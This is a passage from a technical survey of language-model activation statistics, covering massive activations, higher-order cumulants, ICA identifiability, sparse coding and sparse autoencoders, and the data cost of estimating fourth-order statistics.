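Vemula argues instead that massive activations serve a function. Vemula tested models with 160 and 290 million parameters whose residual stream was split into a scratch stream that blocks could erase and a protected stream from which the model read its answer. In the larger model, spikes still appeared in the protected stream, which should have been free of them if they were only a side effect of using one stream for both purposes. The protected stream's largest coordinate was 7 times the median, compared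 with 28 times in a standard model, and was more concentrated on the first token. Penalizing writes to the protected stream increased this concentration.

This experiment rules out one explanation of the spikes, but it doesn't show that a model needs them. Vemula also trained a model with normalised queries and keys. Its largest coordinate was weaker at the first token than elsewhere, yet it reached about the same perplexity as the other models.

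Weakening the effect in a trained model can slightly improve performance. Shi, Wang and colleagues masked a tenth of the coordinates in the attention input, choosing those with large normalisation scales. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B then scored 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points higher on five benchmarks.

### Biases or information

Massive activations behave much more like constants than features. The largest in Llama 2 7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47 and average accuracy at 68.9 per cent. Chen, Lee and colleagues replaced the sink token's whole normalised vector with a precomputed average and also found no loss.

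Researchers describe the effect of this constant differently. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) summarises the 2024 view that tokens with massive activations add nearly the same bias to the attention output of every token. Chen, Lee and colleagues emphasise that the sink adds almost nothing. Either way, the spike dominates the variance but contains little information about the text.

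Outlier dimensions are less constant than massive activations. The rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel studied were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation. A statistic computed over these dimensions therefore includes real information about the input, though an analyst interested in meaning may want to discount it.

Even a constant direction can matter to the network. In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) studied the average direction of the residual stream in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, excluding the first 16 positions to avoid attention sinks. This direction keeps most feed-forward units below their response threshold. Removing it at layer 10 made strong responses about nine times as common, while removing the same amount along a random direction had little effect.

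In a related test on Phi-2, Tuomi replaced the massive-activation coordinates with constants. This raised prediction loss by 0.086, compared with 0.493 for removing the average direction, which suggests that these coordinates carry a little information in this model. Subtracting the mean is therefore reasonable for studying how tokens differ, but a model of what the network computes has to include the mean.

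### Remedies

The table shows how three common remedies affect the two worked examples (the coordinate with a spike of 1,000 and the coordinate with a constant offset of 30).

| Remedy | Spike: average square | Spike: excess kurtosis | Offset: average square |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 978 | 1,017 | 901 |
| Centring | 977 | 1,017 | 1 |
| Centring and per-coordinate scaling | 1 | 1,017 | 1 |
| Dropping the spike token | 1 | 0 | 901 |

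Centring subtracts each coordinate's mean, which removes a constant offset completely. A spike on one token in 1,024 is left almost unchanged, because a single token barely moves the mean.

Per-coordinate scaling then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend this combination, called standardisation, and found that it brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. With a spike, though, the standard deviation is 31, so scaling shrinks the coordinate's ordinary values to about 3 per cent of their size, and they barely affect comparisons between ordinary tokens. Scaling also doesn't change the correlation of 0.999 between two coordinates that spike together, or the excess kurtosis of either.

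Dropping the sink tokens addresses the spike directly. Tuomi's rule of skipping the first 16 positions is simple, but it can miss later spikes. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop has massive activations and may come after those positions. In Mixtral 8x7B, words such as "and" and "of" also have massive activations. Dropping any token whose largest value exceeds a threshold is safer. The analyst can then centre and scale using only the remaining tokens, which handles the offset without shrinking useful values.

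Engineers cannot simply delete these tokens and keep the model working. Chen, Lee and colleagues identify them by the size of their activations, which they set to zero so that the remaining values suit low-precision arithmetic. They then insert precomputed key and value vectors in the next layer to preserve the attention sink.

An analyst can also compute the statistics after the model's own normalisation step, and some researchers scale each activation vector to a fixed length before ICA. In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, normalisation reduces the spike of 1,000 to at most 64. A spike of 64 at one token in 1,024 raises the coordinate's variance from 1 to about 5. That is only 0.1 per cent of the layer's total variance, but the coordinate's excess kurtosis is still about 650.

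## What higher-order statistics can identify

Once an analyst has dealt with extreme activations, statistics above the second order can often recover the feature directions that covariance cannot. How well this works depends mainly on how the directions are arranged and whether the features are independent.

### As many features as dimensions

If a layer has as many independent features as dimensions, and the features' directions are linearly independent, whitening makes those directions perpendicular and leaves only a rotation unknown.

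The fourth cumulant can supply that rotation. For independent features and fixed weights u₁, …, uₙ, Forré shows that

κ₄(u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ) = u₁⁴κ₄(x₁) + … + uₙ⁴κ₄(xₙ)

Variance follows the same rule with squares in place of fourth powers. The squared coordinates of a unit vector always sum to 1, so whitened data have the same variance in every direction. The fourth powers sum to 1 only if exactly one coordinate is nonzero.

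The two perpendicular features from the earlier example are each nonzero on 1 per cent of inputs, and when nonzero are equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each has a variance of 0.01 and a fourth cumulant of 0.0097, so the excess kurtosis along either feature is 97. Along the diagonal between them, both weights are 1/√2, whose fourth power is 1/4, and the excess kurtosis drops to 48.5. An analyst can therefore find the features by searching for the directions with the largest excess kurtosis.

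The same search also finds the two features 60 degrees apart, where PCA returned the horizontal and vertical axes. Whitening stretches the plane until these features are perpendicular, at 45 degrees above and below the horizontal. The excess kurtosis is then 97 along the features and 48.5 along PCA's axes. Fourth moments also rule out the rival explanation with the same covariance, in which two perpendicular features are active on 1.5 and 0.5 per cent of inputs, because those features would give an excess kurtosis of about 64 and 197 along PCA's axes.

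Forré proves that this kind of search is sound in general. For independent features of unit variance, no direction has a larger absolute excess kurtosis than the largest among the features, and only features with that value reach it. The search fails if every feature has zero excess kurtosis, as the three-valued features do at p = 1/3, though their sixth cumulants would still identify them.

### The theorems of Darmois, Skitovich and Comon

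*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) gives the modern statement of a result Comon proved in 1994. If W is square and invertible, and the features are independent and not constant, the distribution of h determines the feature directions if and only if at most one feature is Gaussian.

Comon's result rests on a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved independently in 1953. Suppose that s₁, …, sₙ are independent and not constant, and consider two weighted sums of them:

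L₁ = λ₁s₁ + … + λₙsₙ and L₂ = μ₁s₁ + … + μₙsₙ

If L₁ and L₂ are independent, then every sᵢ with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian.

The sum and difference of the two sparse features have zero covariance, but they are not independent. If the sum is 2, both features equal +1, so the difference is 0. If the sum is 1, only one feature is active, so the difference is +1 or −1. By contrast, the sum and difference of two Gaussian features of equal variance are independent.

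Comon's condition follows from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem. Suppose two different rotations of the whitened data both produce independent coordinates. Each coordinate in the second set is a weighted sum of the coordinates in the first. By the theorem, a non-Gaussian coordinate can have a nonzero weight in only one of these sums, so it must reappear in the second set unchanged, except perhaps for its sign and position. If at most one coordinate is Gaussian, all the others are fixed in this way, and the Gaussian one must lie along the only remaining perpendicular direction.

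With two Gaussian features the argument breaks down, because rotating them within their plane leaves the distribution unchanged.

### More features than dimensions

In a superposed layer, whitening cannot make the feature directions perpendicular, because there are more of them than dimensions. But if the features are independent and none is Gaussian, the distribution of h determines the directions if and only if no two of them are collinear, however many features there are. Wang and Seigal credit this result to Eriksson and Koivunen (2004).

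Cumulant tensors help to explain it. The kth cumulant of a vector is an array with one entry for each choice of k coordinates, and for k = 2 it is the covariance matrix. For independent features,

κₖ(h) = λ₁w₁^(⊗k) + … + λₙwₙ^(⊗k)

Here λⱼ is the kth cumulant of feature j, and wⱼ^(⊗k) is the array of all products of k coordinates of wⱼ. Replacing the scaled directions with rotated mixtures of them leaves the sum unchanged at second order, but most such replacements change it at higher orders.

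If all of the features' cumulants exist, collinearity is the only obstacle to identifying their directions. To see why, suppose two sets of directions both explain the data and together contain N directions, no two of them collinear. Both sets must give the same cumulants at every order. From order N − 1 upwards, the arrays for these N directions are linearly independent and can't cancel, so any direction that belongs to only one set must have λ = 0 at all of these orders. But Forré notes that a variable with no nonzero cumulants beyond some finite order must be Gaussian, which contradicts the assumption that the features are non-Gaussian.

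The requirement that features be non-Gaussian may not be very restrictive for superposed layers. Shi and colleagues describe a quadratic toy model that Scherlis and colleagues analysed in 2022. In the cases they studied, sharing dimensions was optimal only for features with kurtosis above the Gaussian value. Fourth moments could therefore reveal the features that are optimal to superpose in that model.

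### Decomposing the fourth cumulant

To recover the directions in practice, an algorithm has to break the cumulant into its separate terms. This is easiest when there are no more features than dimensions. Multiplying the fourth cumulant by a vector v along two of its four indices leaves a matrix:

M(v) = λ₁(w₁·v)² w₁w₁ᵀ + … + λₙ(wₙ·v)² wₙwₙᵀ

M(v) has the same form as a covariance matrix, but the choice of v changes the weight on each feature. For the two perpendicular features, the variance is 0.01 in every direction. With v = (0.8, 0.6), M(v) is about 0.0062 along one feature and 0.0035 along the other. Because these values differ, the eigenvectors of M(v) must be the feature directions.

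A d × d matrix has at most d linearly independent eigenvectors, so recovering more than d superposed features needs a different approach. One option is to rearrange the fourth cumulant as a d² × d² matrix. If there aren't too many features, its eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the same space as the matrices w₁w₁ᵀ, …, wₙwₙᵀ. Each of these matrices has rank one, while mixtures of them usually have higher rank, so the algorithm searches the space for rank-one matrices.

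For the two perpendicular features, the space consists of the diagonal matrices, and the only rank-one matrices in it belong to the two features. The pentagon's five matrices span all symmetric 2 × 2 matrices, so every direction in the plane gives a rank-one matrix in the space, and the search can't distinguish the features from other directions.

The search works for many more features in high dimensions. For almost any choice of up to d(d − 1)/2 feature directions, the only rank-one matrices in the space are the ones that belong to the features. At d = 4,096, this limit is about 8.4 million directions, far more than the 32,768 features in the earlier example.

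In principle, the fourth cumulant can identify even more. Wang and Seigal cite a theorem that almost every set of directions gives a unique decomposition if the number of features is below (d + 1)(d + 2)(d + 3)/24, rounded up. This bound is about 2.9 billion at d = 4,096 but only 3 at d = 2, where the theorem covers two features but not five. The figure for large d assumes that the analyst knows the cumulant exactly and can carry out the decomposition. A later section covers what estimating the cumulant requires.

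### One Gaussian feature

Activations may also contain a Gaussian component, such as noise or the sum of many weak features. Its fourth cumulant is zero, so it doesn't change the fourth cumulant of h. Forré proves that the directions of independent non-Gaussian features remain identifiable under independent Gaussian noise of any covariance.

Finding the direction of a single Gaussian feature is harder, because it leaves a trace only in the mean and covariance. Wang and Seigal worked out when this is possible. If no two directions are collinear, then all the directions, including the Gaussian one, are identifiable if and only if

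no matrix bbᵀ lies in the span of w₁w₁ᵀ, …, wₙwₙᵀ, unless b is collinear with one of the wⱼ.

The condition involves only second powers, even though the problem concerns non-Gaussian features. Higher cumulants determine all but one direction, and the covariance has to determine the last. But the non-Gaussian features may contain some Gaussian noise, so the analyst doesn't know how much of the covariance to assign to each. If some other bbᵀ lies in the span, moving Gaussian noise between features can keep the covariance the same when b replaces the true direction.

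An example in the plane shows how this happens. Let s₁ and s₂ be non-Gaussian and r₁ and r₂ standard Gaussian, all four independent, and suppose the analyst observes

h₁ = s₁ + r₁ + r₂ and h₂ = s₂ + 2r₂

In this example, s₁ and s₂ are non-Gaussian, r₁ and r₂ are Gaussian with equal variance, and all four are independent. One explanation of the data has features s₁, s₂ − r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Another has features s₁ + r₁, s₂ and r₂, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Within each explanation, the features are independent and only the third is Gaussian. Both explanations produce the same data, (s₁ + r₁ + r₂, s₂ + 2r₂), so no amount of data can show whether the Gaussian feature points along (1, 1) or (1, 2).

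The condition again allows more directions in high dimensions. Almost any set of up to d(d − 1)/2 directions satisfies it, counting the Gaussian one. With one more direction, whether the condition holds depends on d and sometimes on the particular directions. With two or more extra, almost every set fails. In two and three dimensions the limits are two and four directions, one more than the formula gives. This limit matters little to someone who wants only the sparse features, since only the Gaussian direction is in doubt.

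Wang and Seigal turned their proof into an algorithm that decomposes the fourth cumulant and then uses the covariance to find the Gaussian direction. They tried it on synthetic data, small patches of photographs and measurements of proteins.

### The pentagon

The pentagon has no Gaussian features and no two collinear directions, so its directions are identifiable. But the fourth cumulant is not enough to find them, because it is the same in every direction. For any direction in the plane, the fourth powers of the five weights sum to 1.875, so the fourth cumulant is 0.0097 × 1.875, or about 0.0182. Dividing this by the squared variance, 0.025², gives an excess kurtosis of 29.1.

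The data are therefore far from Gaussian, but the value is the same along a feature as between two features. It is also of little use for counting the features, because the hundred evenly spaced features with the same covariance would give 30.0 in every direction.

The directions appear only at higher orders. The kth power of cos θ is a sum of waves cos(jθ), with j = k, k − 2, k − 4 and so on. When we add five copies at intervals of 72 degrees, only the waves with j a multiple of five remain. The j = 0 wave is constant, so it carries no information about direction. Even orders contain only even values of j, so they first depend on direction at the tenth order, where j = 10 appears. Odd orders reach j = 5 at the fifth order, but the odd cumulants of a symmetric feature are all zero.

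For symmetric features, the tenth cumulant is the first to vary with direction. Its magnitude is only about 1.6 per cent larger along a feature than halfway between that feature and the opposite of another.

One-sided features, which equal 1 when active and never −1, are easier to find. Their third cumulant is zero in every direction in the pentagon's plane, but their fifth is proportional to cos(5θ), where θ is the angle from one of the features. The fifth cumulant peaks along the five features, is zero 18 degrees away from them and is negative in the opposite directions. But other sets of five directions could produce the same fifth cumulant, so an analyst would need even higher-order cumulants to rule them out.

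The table compares three arrangements in which every direction has the same variance. Each feature has p = 0.01, and the excess kurtosis is for symmetric features. The last two columns give the lowest order above two at which the cumulant varies with direction.

| Arrangement | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Excess kurtosis between features | Order needed, symmetric | Order needed, one-sided |
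|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular features | 97 | 48.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Triangle | 48.5 | 48.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 29.1 | 29.1 | 10 | 5 |

If a trained layer resembled the toy models, with features arranged as many pentagons in mutually perpendicular planes, the fourth cumulant would separate the planes but not the features within each plane. It would separate the planes because excess kurtosis is half as large in a direction midway between two planes as in a direction within either one. If the feature directions were spread through thousands of dimensions without this regular arrangement, the fourth cumulant could in principle identify them all.

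### Features that merge

In the earlier example h = x₁ − x₂, two one-sided features point in opposite directions along a single line, and no statistic of any order can separate them without a further assumption. If each feature equals 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, h equals +1 on 0.99 per cent of inputs and −1 on another 0.99 per cent. A single symmetric feature that is active on 1.98 per cent of inputs would give h the same distribution.

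Forré describes the general case, in which any two features with collinear directions can be replaced by one feature that combines their values, so the analyst has to treat them as one. Assuming that features are never negative would resolve the ambiguity here, and many SAEs make this assumption by using nonnegative latents. But it would also split a truly symmetric feature into two.

### Features that are not independent

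All the results above assume independent features, which is unrealistic for language. For example, a token about Paris is more likely than average to also be about France. *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022) explains that variables are independent if and only if all their cumulant tensors are diagonal, meaning that every entry involving two different variables is zero. Dependence makes some of these off-diagonal entries nonzero, so the cumulant of h is no longer a sum with one term per feature.

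Some forms of dependence between features don't prevent identification. Garrote-López and Stephenson (2024), in *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis*, study features that fall into mutually independent groups but may depend on one another within a group. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, show that it is enough for the average of each feature not to change with the value of any other single feature. No weaker condition of this kind guarantees a unique answer. In their simulations, methods that required full independence could give worse estimates than methods that required only this condition on averages.

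Their condition allows two features to be active together any number of times, provided that the sign of each is random given the other. But the average of a feature that only takes the values 0 and 1 is its activation probability, so the condition requires that such a feature be no more likely to be active when another is. Features for Paris and France would violate this, because text that mentions Paris is more likely to mention France.

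Hierarchies create a more basic ambiguity. Suppose a network has a feature for animals along w₁ and another for dogs along w₂, and every token about a dog activates both. Its activations are w₁ for other animals and w₁ + w₂ for dogs. A network with one feature for animals other than dogs, along w₁, and another for dogs, along w₁ + w₂, would produce identical activations, so the data cannot be used to determine which description of the network is better. If tokens about dogs and tokens about other animals are both rare, the second pair of features is very nearly independent, so ICA will tend to return that pair.

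### From directions to activities

If there are no more features than dimensions, inverting W gives each feature's strength on a given input. With more features than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of strengths produce the same activation, so knowing every feature direction is not enough to tell which features are active. Wang and Seigal note that in this case one may recover the directions but not the features' values.

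Sparsity can make the answer unique. If at most k features are active at once, two different combinations can produce the same activation only if some set of 2k or fewer directions is linearly dependent. In the pentagon, any two directions are linearly independent, so an analyst can always identify a single active feature. Any three are dependent, so two active features can be mistaken for a different combination. If the features at 0 and 72 degrees both equal 1, the activation points directly away from the feature at 216 degrees, and that feature alone with a strength of −1.62 would produce the same activation. At p = 0.01, such overlap is rare because two or more features are active on only about one input in a thousand.

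In practice, researchers use a stronger condition that also allows for noise. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain the restricted isometry property, which requires that

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for some small δ and every x with at most 2k nonzero entries. In other words, W must roughly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors. Random directions usually have this property if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(n/k). Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the example of a million features with 100 active at once. A nonlinear decoder would need about 920 dimensions, while a single linear readout would need about 20,000. A typical layer of 4,096 dimensions lies between the two. These figures take the unknown constants in the bounds to be 1, so they are only rough guides, and the directions in a trained network are not random.

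### Sparse coding

Sparse coding uses sparsity to find the directions as well as the activities. Olshausen and Field introduced its best-known form in 1996, in work on natural images. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, describe the method as two alternating steps. The first keeps the directions fixed and finds strengths for each input that minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty:

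‖h − Wx‖² + λ(|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

The second keeps the strengths fixed and adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error, without letting their lengths grow.

The sparsity penalty depends on the whole distribution of the data, unlike a cumulant of fixed order. This helps with the pentagon. Suppose we turn all five candidate directions by 18 degrees. They can still reconstruct every activation perfectly, but each activation that needed one feature now needs two, and the total strength rises by 5.1 per cent. The penalty is therefore lower for the true directions than for the rotated ones, while the covariance and the fourth cumulant are the same for both.

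Sparse coding requires features to be sparse and to occur in enough different combinations, but unlike ICA, it doesn't require them to be independent. Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that under these conditions, the directions and strengths are unique up to order and scale. Hierarchies are still a problem. In the animal example, if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, describing a dog with both features takes a total strength of 2, while a single unit direction along w₁ + w₂ takes only 1.41. Sparse coding would therefore choose the combined direction, as ICA would.

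An early comparison on word vectors supports both sides of the wider dispute. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues compared a form of sparse coding with singular value decomposition, a second-moment method. According to Klindt and colleagues, the two methods predicted human behaviour and brain scans about equally well. In a test of interpretability, however, sparse coding had a precision of 92 per cent, compared with 46 per cent for singular value decomposition.

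### When sparse autoencoders recover the features

The uniqueness theorems don't guarantee that an algorithm will find the unique solution. Klindt and colleagues point out that finding the sparsest code is NP-hard in general, and that solving a separate optimisation problem for every input takes a lot of computation. An SAE avoids per-input optimisation by training an encoder to produce the code in one step. They argue that this encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, is too weak to recover the codes optimally, and cite evidence that more expressive encoders do better.

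Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data with known features. They kept an SAE's learned directions but replaced its encoder with a sparse-coding algorithm that solves for each input separately. This did not close the gap. When they gave the same algorithm the true directions, it recovered the features almost perfectly at every scale they tested, even for combinations of features that had not occurred in training. The main problem was therefore the SAE's directions, many of which were substantially wrong. Classical sparse coding learned better directions than SAEs in small problems, but it also failed when there were many features.

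Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Chen and colleagues that a variant of the SAE recovers the true features if the activations follow a particular statistical model. They also cite Tang and colleagues (2026), who show that the objectives of SAEs and related methods can have several solutions, including ones with dead latents.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead proves that two SAEs trained on the same data have nearly the same directions and codes under certain conditions. Both SAEs must reconstruct every activation to within a small error, and their codes must be sparse and give the best possible reconstruction from the latents they use. The codes must also vary enough within each combination of active latents. This agreement doesn't guarantee that the SAEs have recovered the network's own features, because both could learn the combined direction for dogs.

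## What it costs to estimate higher-order statistics

The uniqueness theorems in the previous section assume that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the activations. In practice, tokens, memory and computing time are limited, and estimating higher-order statistics needs far more of all three than estimating the covariance does.

### The size of the fourth cumulant

For a layer with d = 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, the third cumulant about 11 billion and the fourth about 12 trillion. At four bytes per entry, they take up 34 megabytes, 46 gigabytes and 47 terabytes. Every token contributes to every entry, so estimating the whole fourth cumulant from a million tokens takes more than 10¹⁹ multiplications.

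The signal in each entry is also weaker in the fourth cumulant than in the covariance. Suppose a direction has equal weight, 1/64, on all 4,096 coordinates. Extra variance of 1 along this direction adds 1/4,096 to each covariance entry, but a fourth cumulant of 1 along it adds only about 1/16,800,000 to each fourth-cumulant entry. If the coordinates have unit variance, the sampling error in a typical entry estimated from N tokens is about 1/√N in both cases. An algorithm therefore has to combine far more entries to find the direction from the fourth cumulant.

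Measuring kurtosis along a known direction takes much less data. In the earlier example, a feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 gave an excess kurtosis of 0.98. Estimating this from a million tokens would give a standard error of about 0.1, nearly all of it from the hundred or so tokens on which the feature is active.

### A direction hidden from the covariance

Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, measure the cost of finding an unknown direction with the spiked cumulant model. (The "spike" is a special direction, not a massive activation.) The model has two classes of inputs. Inputs in the first class are Gaussian, with mean zero and the identity as covariance. Inputs in the second class are

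x = S(√β g u + z)

where u is an unknown unit direction, z is standard Gaussian noise, g is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and β sets the strength of the signal. The matrix S whitens the result by shrinking it along u. At β = 10, the values along u form two humps centred near +0.95 and −0.95, with a variance of exactly 1. Both classes therefore have the same mean and covariance, and PCA cannot tell them apart.

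Székely and colleagues proved that no test can reliably distinguish the classes if the number of samples grows more slowly than d. With slightly more samples, a search through every candidate direction worked in small experiments. Each coordinate of u had two possible values, so the same search in 4,096 dimensions would have to try about 10¹²³³ directions.

Algorithms whose running time grows only as a power of d appear to need about d² samples, or 16.8 million for d = 4,096. With more than that, a fourth-degree polynomial of each sample is enough to separate the classes. Without whitening, a second-degree polynomial would work with about d samples.

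The researchers also trained two-layer networks on labelled examples from both classes and compared them with random features, a method that leaves the first layer at its random starting values and trains only the second. The table shows how the number of samples grows with d, including for a simpler task in which the second class is Gaussian with a larger variance along u.

| | Direction visible in the covariance | Direction hidden in the fourth cumulant |
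|---|---|---|
| Possible in principle | d | d |
| Efficient algorithms | d | d² |
| Trained two-layer networks | d | d² |
| Random features | d² | No better than chance at d² |

Random features fail on the second task because, with about d² samples, they can fit only a second-degree polynomial, and the task needs a fourth-degree one. The trained networks succeed because some of their hidden units turn towards u.

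### How firm the d² barrier is

The d² figure for efficient algorithms depends partly on an unproven conjecture. Székely and colleagues showed that low-degree polynomials cannot separate the classes with fewer samples. They relied on the low-degree conjecture, which holds that if such polynomials fail on a sufficiently symmetric and noisy problem, every efficient algorithm fails too.

The general conjecture is false. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) refuted a version that also covers slower algorithms, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version. Mao constructed random graphs that low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish from pure noise but a fast test based on matrix rank can, even after a small share of the edges has been changed at random.

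Mao's counterexample depends on a special algebraic structure from error-correcting codes, and it gives no faster method for the spiked cumulant model. Buhai and colleagues think low-degree results may still count as evidence of hardness if researchers use them more carefully.

*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) provides separate evidence for the barrier. It proves that a large part of the *sum-of-squares* family of powerful optimisation methods fails with slightly fewer than d^(k/2) samples when the kth moment is the first to differ from a Gaussian's. This threshold is d² for k = 4 and d³ for k = 6, and in 4,096 dimensions d³ is about 69 billion samples. The three-valued feature that is active on a third of inputs would fall under the k = 6 case, because its excess kurtosis is zero.

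Some algorithms beat the barrier when the data contain no noise. Buhai and colleagues cite lattice reduction, used in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), but note that it fails under even a vanishing amount of random noise. It is therefore unlikely to help with network activations.

### What this means for sparse features

The number of samples needed, n, also depends on how non-Gaussian the direction is. In one bound that Székely and colleagues derive, n appears only in the combination K²n/d², where K is the excess kurtosis along the hidden direction. This suggests that roughly d²/K² samples are needed, if we take the unknown constant to be 1.

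By this estimate, finding the feature with strength 10 on one token in 10,000 from its kurtosis would take about 17 million tokens. PCA needs a similar number, about 41 million, to find it from its variance. But a feature with strength 1 on one token in 100 raises the variance by the same 1 per cent and has an excess kurtosis of only 0.009. PCA would still need about 41 million tokens to find it, while a search based on kurtosis would need about 200 billion. In 4,096 dimensions, the kurtosis search needs fewer tokens than PCA when a feature's strength exceeds about eight standard deviations of the background.

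Sparse features in superposition may be easier to find than this comparison implies. In the earlier example with 32,768 features in 4,096 dimensions, the excess kurtosis along each feature is about 5, so finding them would take around 650,000 tokens. PCA cannot find these features with any number of tokens. The token estimate is very rough because the theory covers one non-Gaussian direction in Gaussian noise, not thousands that overlap.

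### FastICA and gradient descent

The most popular ICA algorithm, FastICA, avoids computing the fourth cumulant by searching for one direction at a time. It starts from a random unit vector w and repeatedly replaces it with

E[x G′(w·x)] − E[G″(w·x)] w

rescaled to length 1. The function G, called the contrast, measures how non-Gaussian the values along w are. The algorithm stores only 4,096 numbers for each direction, and each update takes a few thousand multiplications per token.

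The search for a hidden direction is hardest at the start, when it begins from a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/64 with the hidden one. If the covariance reveals the hidden direction, the average pull towards it is proportional to the overlap. If only the fourth cumulant reveals it, the pull is proportional to the cube of the overlap, or about 1/262,000, and sampling noise easily hides it.

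Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* that FastICA needs about d⁴ samples to find the hidden direction in its first step, where d is the input dimension. With d² samples the step makes no real progress, and between d³ and d⁴ it makes only partial progress. In their simulations, repeating the step did not make FastICA succeed with d² samples.

They also found that online stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts w slightly after each new sample, needs about d³ samples. A smoothed version, which also evaluates the contrast at directions far from w, can reduce this to d². The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors.

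| Method for a direction hidden in the fourth cumulant | Samples | At d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | d | 4,096 |
| Smoothed gradient descent with a kurtosis contrast | d² | 17 million |
| Ordinary online gradient descent | d³ | 69 billion |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |

Smoothing lowers the requirement to d² only if the contrast suits the data. Kurtosis works in this model, but the two contrasts that most software uses leave the requirement at d³. Engineers prefer those contrasts because they grow more slowly than a fourth power and are less sensitive to outliers. This trade-off matters for language models because one massive activation can dominate an estimate of kurtosis.

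Another option is to run PCA first and apply FastICA to the leading components. With 64 components, d⁴ falls to about 17 million. But this would discard many of the rare features the analyst hoped to find.

Real data can be more favourable than the model. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on small patches of photographs. It made no progress with 2d samples but found a non-Gaussian direction with 2d², which they attribute to the strong non-Gaussianity of photographs. The two-humped distribution has negative excess kurtosis, unlike a sparse feature, but the theory still predicted the number of samples well when they replaced it with a sharply peaked, heavy-tailed one.

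### Learning pairwise statistics first

If higher-order structure takes more data to find, a network should learn it later in training. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, tested this on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. (Researchers have found the same order in trained classifiers.)

Researchers trained a standard diffusion network on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. During training, they tested it on both the photographs and samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network removed noise equally well from both, so it was not yet using anything beyond the mean and covariance. After that it did better on the photographs. The network learned in the same order on a second data set, of faces.

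To explain the order, Bardone and colleagues analysed a denoiser with a single hidden unit. It finds a direction visible in the covariance with slightly more than d samples, but needs at least about d³ to find an independent direction detectable in the fourth cumulant but not in the covariance. The experiment supports the order but not the exact sample requirements. They acknowledge that the real network moved beyond the Gaussian stage sooner than even a requirement of d² samples would explain, and suggest that this is because their model completely separates pairwise from higher-order structure.

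### When the covariance gives a hint

In real data, a direction with high variance may be active together with a non-Gaussian one. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) shows that finding the non-Gaussian direction can then take far fewer samples. In the paper's model, the strength along a direction u is a Gaussian variable λ with extra variance, and the strength along a second direction v is a variable ν that equals +1 or −1, whitened as before. Gradient descent needs about d³ samples to find v if λ and ν are independent, but about d log² d can be enough if they have a fixed positive correlation.

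The early stages of learning show why. Write αᵤ and αᵥ for the overlaps of the learned direction with u and v. While both are small, αᵥ grows at a rate of approximately

c₁αᵤ + c₂αᵥ³

where c₁ is zero if λ and ν are independent. At a starting overlap of 1/64, αᵤ is 4,096 times as large as αᵥ³. The correlation therefore lets the growing overlap with u pull the learned direction towards v. A single unit gets this help only if its starting overlaps have the same sign, which happens in half of all runs. A wide network usually has some units that start correctly.

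The correlation also affects the covariance. Suppose u and v are perpendicular, ν is the sign of λ, and the signal strengths are 5 for u and 10 for v, as in the paper's simulations. The covariance within their plane then has diagonal entries of 6 and 1 and off-diagonal entries of about 1.7. Its first principal direction lies 17 degrees from u towards v, so its overlap with v is 0.29, compared with the 1/64 expected by chance. Both principal variances in the plane, 6.5 and 0.48, differ from the background value of 1, so PCA can find the plane with relatively little data. Higher-order statistics are then needed only to find v within those two dimensions.

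Bardone and Goldt checked whether the networks were only learning this covariance. They tested a two-layer network on a matched Gaussian during training, and its performance there diverged from its performance on the real inputs after about 10,000 steps, compared with more than a million when the strengths were independent. So with the covariance as a starting point, the network began using higher-order information much earlier. Tilting u towards v without correlating their strengths did not help.

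This shortcut can help only a little with rare features. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10,000, and always together with a common feature that is active on one token in 10. The correlation between their activity is still only 0.03. The theory covers weak correlations, but only if they stay fixed as d grows, so it doesn't give the number of samples needed for a correlation this small.

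### Searching over directions

These costs are one reason why researchers prefer second moments, whatever the fourth cumulant could identify in theory.

SAEs avoid the full tensor much as FastICA does. An SAE with 32,768 latents on a layer of 4,096 dimensions has about 270 million weights, roughly 40,000 times fewer than the distinct entries of the fourth cumulant. It learns its directions together and never computes a cumulant, which saves memory and computation but not necessarily data. If a direction is weakly non-Gaussian and can't be detected from the covariance, the evidence for a d² barrier applies to an SAE as much as to any other efficient method.

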